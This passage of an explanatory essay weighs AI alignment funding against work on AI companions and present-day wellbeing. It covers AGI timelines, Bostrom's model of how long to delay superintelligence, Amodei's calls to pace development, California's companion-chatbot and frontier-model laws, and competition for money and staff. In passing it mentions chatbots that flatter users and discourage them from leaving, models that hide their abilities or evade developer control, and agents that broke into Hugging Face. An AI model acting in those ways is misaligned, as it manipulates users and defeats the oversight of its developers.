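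The reply is that this donor is protecting her own record. If 1,000 donors each refuse because their own grant will probably achieve nothing, nobody funds the work, even if their grants together would probably have succeeded. A donor who is averse to terrible outcomes for the world, rather than to grants that achieve nothing, has more reason to fund it. Duffy found that this kind of aversion made reducing existential risk look better relative to the other causes, but not clearly better than all of them.

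Neither kind of caution gives a donor much reason to fund the companion, which has no proven lasting benefit. A donor who wants to be sure of helping someone would do better to give to StrongMinds or pay for the phone calls.

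## How the arrival date of advanced AI changes the comparison

Alignment research can prevent a catastrophe only if developers have the results before they build the system that would cause it. If that system is 25 years away, other researchers could do the foundation's alignment study in 2040, probably on models more like the dangerous ones. If it is three years away, there will be no later chance to do the study. Early arrival also weakens the case for social programmes that take years to help people, because advanced AI might kill those people or make the programmes unnecessary first. For both reasons, someone who expects advanced AI soon has a stronger case for funding alignment first.

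But early arrival also reduces the value of slow alignment work. If the foundation's three-year grant began in January 2027 and the dangerous system arrived in January 2029, the alignment team would do a third of its work too late. MacAskill makes a similar point about the effective altruism movement in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. Recruitment and fundraising usually take years, so they have less time to produce results if AGI is close. By the same reasoning, a course that trains new alignment researchers could lose as much of its value as a lunch club would.

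### An early date and a late one

Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. Allowing a year for delays gives an early date of 2029. The late date is 2050, the median expert forecast for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records.

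These dates are for different events. Amodei was describing AI that is better than people at essentially everything, and said only that it could come that soon. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system might be dangerous, or discover new medicines, long before it meets either definition.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

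MacAskill gives a reason to take both dates seriously. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on AI, and they can't do so forever. If that spending doesn't produce better-than-human AI within ten years, he expects the chance of it arriving in any later year to be much lower.

### One programme under two dates

Suppose a charity can spend $200,000 on either of two projects. One pays for weekly phone calls to 2,000 lonely people throughout 2027 and raises their life satisfaction by 0.2 points for that year, which is worth 400 WELLBYs. The other sets up neighbourhood clubs that run for ten years. The clubs give the same benefit to 100 people in 2027, 300 in 2028 and 500 in each of the next eight years.

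If advanced AI arrives at the start of 2029 and ends the clubs' benefits, the totals are:

| Project | Arrival in 2029 | Arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| A year of phone calls | 400 WELLBYs | 400 WELLBYs |
| Ten years of clubs | 80 WELLBYs | 880 WELLBYs |

The charity doesn't know the date, so it should average over the possibilities. If these were the only two dates, the clubs would be the better choice as long as the chance of arrival in 2029 was below 60%.

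However, the clubs might still bring benefits after advanced AI arrives. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, a 45% chance that it makes the clubs redundant, and a 50% chance that people still need them. On average, half of the later benefits would then remain, and the clubs would be worth 480 WELLBYs even if AI arrived in 2029. If the 5% chance of catastrophe were the only threat to those benefits, the clubs would be worth 840 WELLBYs. The argument that early AI shortens the benefits therefore depends mostly on AI going well enough to solve the problem some other way. That outcome is easier to imagine for a disease than for loneliness, because a cure for loneliness wouldn't replace the friends people had made at the clubs.

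The companionship trial is more like the clubs than the phone calls, because most of its value would come after it reported its results at the end of 2028. If advanced AI arrived in 2029, the trial would have achieved little beyond the relief its participants got.

### Relief now and habits that last

Relieving loneliness this year is valuable whatever happens later. A woman who is less lonely in 2027 has had a better year, even if everything changes in 2029. It may also be too late to help her if we wait, because many people over 75 will die before 2050 regardless of what happens to AI. This is a good argument for the phone calls. It supports an AI companion only if the companion actually relieves loneliness, and it doesn't show that this relief is worth more than a lower risk of catastrophe.

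Another reply is that people may form their habits of relating to AI before advanced systems arrive. Heavy users of Character.AI tended to remain heavy users a year later, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested. If people grow used to chatbots that flatter them and discourage them from leaving, they may accept the same behaviour from systems with far more influence over their lives. On this view, the design of companions is more urgent if advanced AI arrives early.

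This is plausible but speculative, because nobody has followed people through a change that large, and a much more capable AI might alter their habits again within months. The argument also works better for some projects than others. A company can make its chatbot less flattering within weeks, while a researcher who wants to follow children's friendships for ten years would finish long after 2029.

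### How long to wait

Governments and companies can try to change when advanced AI arrives. A later date gives alignment researchers more time, but people whom advanced AI might have saved die in the meantime. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom tries to find the best balance for people now alive.

Bostrom turns the 40 years that people have left on average, and the 1,400 they would have after a successful launch, into yearly death rates of 2.5% and about 0.07%. The risk that a launch kills everyone falls by a fixed proportion every year as safety research advances. His formula for the best delay amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

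(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after superintelligence, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year reduces it by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime. They would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths cost about as much as two points of risk. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months. Other starting points give very different answers:

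| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. A short wait is enough if the research is very fast. If it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that, on these assumptions, an immediate launch is justified even at a 50% risk.

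Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions to the model. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay in the example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to zero. It rises to 1.1 years if extra years also matter less to someone who already has many. That last assumption is reasonable, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once.

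Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one version, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If building the system would otherwise take five years, building it immediately and then pausing would be better still.

### Objections to the model

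Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which is too high for short delays. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the people now alive. The 2.5% rate gives the right average lifespan, but it stays the same every year, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. With the actual rate, the best delay in the first example rises from eight months to roughly ten years. The correction matters less if life after superintelligence would be twice as good and people care 3% less about each later year, because waiting then postpones an improvement that everyone wants soon. Even so, the best delay rises from nothing to a little over two years.

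Much also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If researchers could slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom accepts that a delay of 50 years might then make sense, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a permanent dictatorship by whoever controls the AI.

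Some readers of Bostrom's paper object to counting only years of life and their quality, because people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agrees, and presents the analysis as one part of a fuller moral view. Another reader argues that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on a tiny chance of immortality. This objection has some merit, because in the simplest version of the model a 3% chance of success is enough to justify a launch.

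In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a few per cent risk of catastrophe could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Sharing safety techniques might therefore sometimes make a catastrophe more likely, because a company that had planned to wait might launch once the techniques brought the risk down to a level it would accept.

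### Who would gain from speed

The best launch date also depends on age. Suppose a widower of 82 has an 8% chance of dying this year, and the risk from AI is falling by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula implies that he should want superintelligence launched once the risk falls to about 43%. A healthy 20-year-old already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so she gains almost no safety from an earlier launch. She would do better to wait until the risk was much lower, or until she was older.

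Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for speed. Many of them are the people whom supporters of present wellbeing most want to help. A trustee who cares most about a lonely widow could favour faster AI, which might bring her a cure, over a slower and safer path that mainly protects her grandchildren.

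The widow might not be grateful to her. Bostrom mentions that old people care about their grandchildren, though he thinks young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value staying alive, but it also suggests that many would hesitate to accept a substantial risk of immediate death for better health.

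### Slowing down for people now alive

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down, although he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thinks AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also worries that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

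He wants outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the pace of development, and eventually an international agreement. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to slow down, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom also thinks researchers learn fastest once they have the right system to study, but he thinks they won't have it until AGI exists, and he would hurry to reach that point. They disagree partly about whether today's models are already similar enough to the dangerous ones.

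Concern for people now alive could support Amodei, as a rough calculation shows. About 124 million people, or 1.5% of those now alive, would die during a two-year delay. If the delay halved the risk of extinction, it would save more lives than were lost during it whenever the initial risk was above about 3%. At an initial risk of 1%, the deaths during the delay would outnumber the lives saved, assuming that superintelligence would otherwise have prevented those deaths. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

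The delay also has to reduce the risk. Bostrom warns that a pause could push development into less careful countries, or let hardware accumulate until progress resumes with a dangerous jump. If a pause comes too early, people may be less willing to accept another when they need it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. The delay from Anthropic's first step towards a speed limit is much shorter than a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He supposes that six more generations might lead to dangerously powerful AI, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Häggström thinks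 AI developers should stop, and compares them to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects the effort to require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Like Amodei, he wants more time for safety research, but he doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to confidently align superintelligence.

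A successful slowdown would also help the slower projects. If advanced AI arrived at the start of 2031 instead of the start of 2029, the neighbourhood clubs would produce another 200 WELLBYs, even if their benefits ended when it arrived. The alignment team could also finish its three years of work.

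## Whether the two agendas compete for money, people and attention

Whether the two agendas compete may differ for money, people, attention and laws. The foundation's two applicants compete because it can spend its $2 million only once. An engineer can't work full time in two laboratories. But a newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and lonely teenagers, and a legislature can pass a law on each.

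### Public attention

Critics of the concern about existential risk often say that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. They have mostly made this case in newspapers and interviews. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out formally so that they could test each step. They call it the Distraction Argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
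   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and call for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate on laws about possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

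Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the increase and the alarm. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already powerful, and tobacco and energy companies used similar power to play down risks. There is little evidence that AI companies prefer to talk about the future. When Google's image generator produced biased pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

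They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one danger can spread to others. They accept that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend months cleaning training data, which would do little about some existential risks. But they find the argument largely unsupported overall.

The paper's explanation of the investment boom is convincing. Its evidence about politicians is weaker, because a list of bills that became law can't show which others would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's veto is also weaker evidence than it was, since he signed a narrower bill on catastrophic risks in 2025. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so independent evidence would help.

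Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis that Grunewald published in 2023, a few months after prominent scientists and executives had warned that AI could cause human extinction. He found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady, judging by Google searches, and that organisations working on present harms were still raising money. This makes it unlikely that the warnings severely distracted people from those harms. But ChatGPT had made people more curious about almost everything to do with AI, so searches about biased software, for example, could have doubled when they would have tripled without the warnings.

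Arvind Narayanan, one of the computer scientists whom Loi and colleagues quote against estimates of existential risk, has since said he was wrong about the Distraction Argument. He distinguishes two claims, one about what individuals think and one about the coalitions that influence policy, and he doesn't think events have supported either.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes individuals less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Depending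 on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The warnings made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased it by 0.18 points. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe even after reading about extinction.

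One result in the second experiment did point towards distraction. People who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of them were true, three or four would still pass the usual significance test by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold (P = 0.051, against 0.05). It didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger, so chance is the most likely explanation.

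However, survey participants can give every danger the highest rating, while editors and parliamentary committees have limited space and time. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about a chatbot and a suicidal teenager. The experiments didn't test this trade-off, because the control group read nothing instead of a story about another danger. Attitudes at the end of a survey also can't show what editors or politicians will do over several years.

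Researchers could test whether the two subjects compete for attention by counting the articles, parliamentary questions and hearing hours on each before and after a prominent warning, and then comparing newspapers that covered the warning heavily with those that barely mentioned it. Podcasts would be another source. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme, and found 209 conclusions about existential risk and 98 about AI's effects on human relationships. These totals can't show that one subject displaced the other, because they may reflect whom Fridman invited. A better test would be whether guests say less about relationships in episodes where they talk at length about extinction.

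The agendas hardly compete in individual opinion, and concern about one may slightly increase concern about the other. It is still unclear whether they compete for news coverage. Attention to harm could also work against the companionship trial, because stories about teenagers' deaths may build support for regulating chatbots while making a woman less willing to let her isolated father try one.

### Laws on companions and on frontier models

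California offers some evidence that lawmakers can attend to both subjects. In 2025 its legislature passed one law on companion chatbots and another on the most powerful AI models, and Governor Newsom signed them two weeks apart.

The first is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Its operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is artificial. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual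 losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The second law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the bill protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in the bill, such as a model evading its developer's control.

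The laws deal with largely separate dangers, so passing one would have been a poor substitute for passing the other. If a chatbot's replies contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents and fall outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. A model that hid its abilities from its developer could still comply fully with the companion law.

Many of the same politicians supported both bills. Of the 28 senators who voted for the companion bill, 26 also voted for SB 53 and the other two didn't vote on it, according to the roll calls in the California Legislature's bill analyses *SB 243* (2025) and *SB 53* (2025). However, the Senate voted on SB 53 in May, when it was much easier to support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's early analysis, *SB 53*, describes protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster, but not the safety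 plans that companies now have to publish.

Campaigners also worked across the two agendas. In September 2025, Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, sent Newsom a letter supporting the bill on behalf of more than 20 organisations, including Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education. The organisations argue that lawmakers failed to act when social media was new, that children were harmed as a result, and that the same companies are now leading the race to build advanced AI. They add that whistleblowers could have warned the public years earlier if the law had protected them.

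This is good evidence that groups worried about children's wellbeing saw a frontier-safety law as part of their cause. But signing a letter takes little effort, so it doesn't show how these groups divided their staff between the two bills, or whether they would have campaigned for SB 53 if it had meant giving up the companion bill.

Companies' objections weakened both bills more than competition between the bills did. Lawmakers removed independent audits from SB 53 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they made these changes to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers also removed outside audits from the companion bill and restricted its three-hour reminders to users who are minors. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support for the companion bill because it thought the changes to it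 would give users a false sense of protection.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, TechNet and other trade groups still objected that the companion bill covered general-purpose chatbots. Excluding those chatbots would have defeated much of the bill's purpose, since most people in the British survey who used AI for companionship had used a general-purpose assistant. Even as passed, the law does little for an isolated adult who withdraws from other people without mentioning suicide.

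China has regulated companions separately as well. Its rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom human-like agents. A companion law can therefore take products away from people who find them helpful as well as from people they harm. Those who put present wellbeing first want both to prevent harm and to provide company, and here the two aims conflict. This conflict is little evidence of whether regulating companions leaves lawmakers less time for frontier models.

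In California, the agendas seem to have helped each other slightly. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws enacted that year, so two bills clearly didn't use up the legislature's capacity. A smaller parliament with fewer staff might have had to choose. Researchers could learn more by following many legislatures for several years to see whether passing one kind of law makes the other more or less likely. They would also need to look at bills that died in committee, since a bill that ran out of time would be the clearest sign of competition.

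### Where the money would otherwise go

An extra dollar for alignment takes money from the wellbeing agenda only if the donor would otherwise have given it to that agenda. Suppose alignment charities raise an extra $10 million. If $6 million would otherwise have gone to preventing pandemics, $3 million would have stayed in donors' bank accounts and $1 million would have paid for malaria nets, then research on AI companions has lost no funding. Alignment can draw little money away from a field that few donors support.

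OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is one funder that does have to choose. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to two areas: health and curing diseases, and "AI resilience", or protection against the risks that AI creates. The announcement didn't say how much each would get, but because the total is fixed, any money spent on one reduces what is left for the other.

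Even so, this isn't quite a choice between companionship and alignment. A search for new drugs would come under health but wouldn't reduce loneliness in the short run. Resilience could include defending hospitals against hackers, which wouldn't make any AI system pursue the right goals. To see how much of the pledge serves either agenda, someone would have to sort the individual grants by what they pay for.

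Funders that specialise in present harms don't seem to have moved their money to existential risk. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

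These grants don't prove that the warnings helped. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have decided before the warnings appeared, and its interest in AI was probably growing anyway. The money also went to preventing harm, so we can't infer from it whether anyone wants to fund a trial of companions for isolated people over 75.

Competition is probably strongest within effective altruism, where donors are used to comparing very different causes. A donor who reads the Happier Lives Institute's estimates and then an argument about AI risk may move her whole donation. Open Philanthropy limits this competition by dividing its money between moral outlooks. If the share for long-term causes is fixed, a new alignment grant takes money from another long-term project, and work on present wellbeing loses money only if the organisation changes the shares. In that case, most of the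 loss would fall on health and poverty work, since even the Happier Lives Institute's plans for 2026 included no project on loneliness or AI.

Funders could largely answer this question by publishing, with each grant, the best proposal they rejected in its favor. The two agendas would be competing for money if alignment grants often displaced companionship trials or therapy charities, but hardly at all if they mostly displaced other alignment grants. At present, the agendas certainly compete within a single budget like the foundation's, but competition between the two fields as a whole looks weak.

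### Who could do either job

If the foundation chose the alignment team, its $2 million would fund six researchers for three years, at about $111,000 per researcher per year, including all costs. The companionship trial would need recruiters whom isolated older adults trust, interviewers, a statistician and an engineer. Only the statistician and the engineer could plausibly move to the alignment team, because skill at interviewing lonely 85-year-olds doesn't help in testing whether a model is hiding what it can do.

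The debates also call for different expertise. Koçak and colleagues compared opposing arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that disputes about existential risk depend mainly on forecasts and on beliefs about cause and effect. Definitions and values matter much more in disputes about AI and relationships. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, cited reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the reductions, but questioned whether a result achieved with an artificial partner is the good that matters. More machine learning research wouldn't resolve that disagreement, though a philosopher might help. The comparison covers only one podcast, so its findings may not hold for researchers in general.

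People who can work on both agendas are likely to be scarce. Kirk and colleagues needed someone who could alter a model's internal numbers to make it warmer and someone who could run a trial with 2,028 people. Engineers with the first skill could also work on detecting deception in advanced models, where the pay and prestige may be higher. But some of the problems the two agendas address share technical causes, so an engineer may serve both in one job, for instance by finding out why models flatter people.

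Career advisers can steer people towards one field. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, decided to concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. It kept its older material online, but a graduate who asks it where to work is now more likely to hear about AI risk. This draws people away from other work. Few of them would probably have studied companionship, so other causes, such as global health, may lose more people than companionship research does.

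Anthropic made a more direct trade in 2026, when it moved about 150 product engineers from building features to working on security, reliability and privacy. If some of them had been improving how Claude responds to lonely users, that work presumably slowed down. But the move was not simply a transfer from wellbeing to alignment, because better security makes a model harder to steal without changing its goals, and better privacy protects people who tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell their families. Anthropic reassigned people it already had, which suggests that good engineers are scarce even at a company that can pay very high salaries.

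The two fields therefore do compete for people, but mostly for engineers and researchers with quantitative skills. Employers could measure this competition by asking everyone who accepts an alignment job what they would have done instead. Even a small overlap could matter to the wellbeing field, because it may be much smaller than alignment. If 1,000 people joined alignment teams next year and 2% of them would otherwise have worked on AI for wellbeing, those 20 people would have enlarged a wellbeing field of 200 by a tenth.
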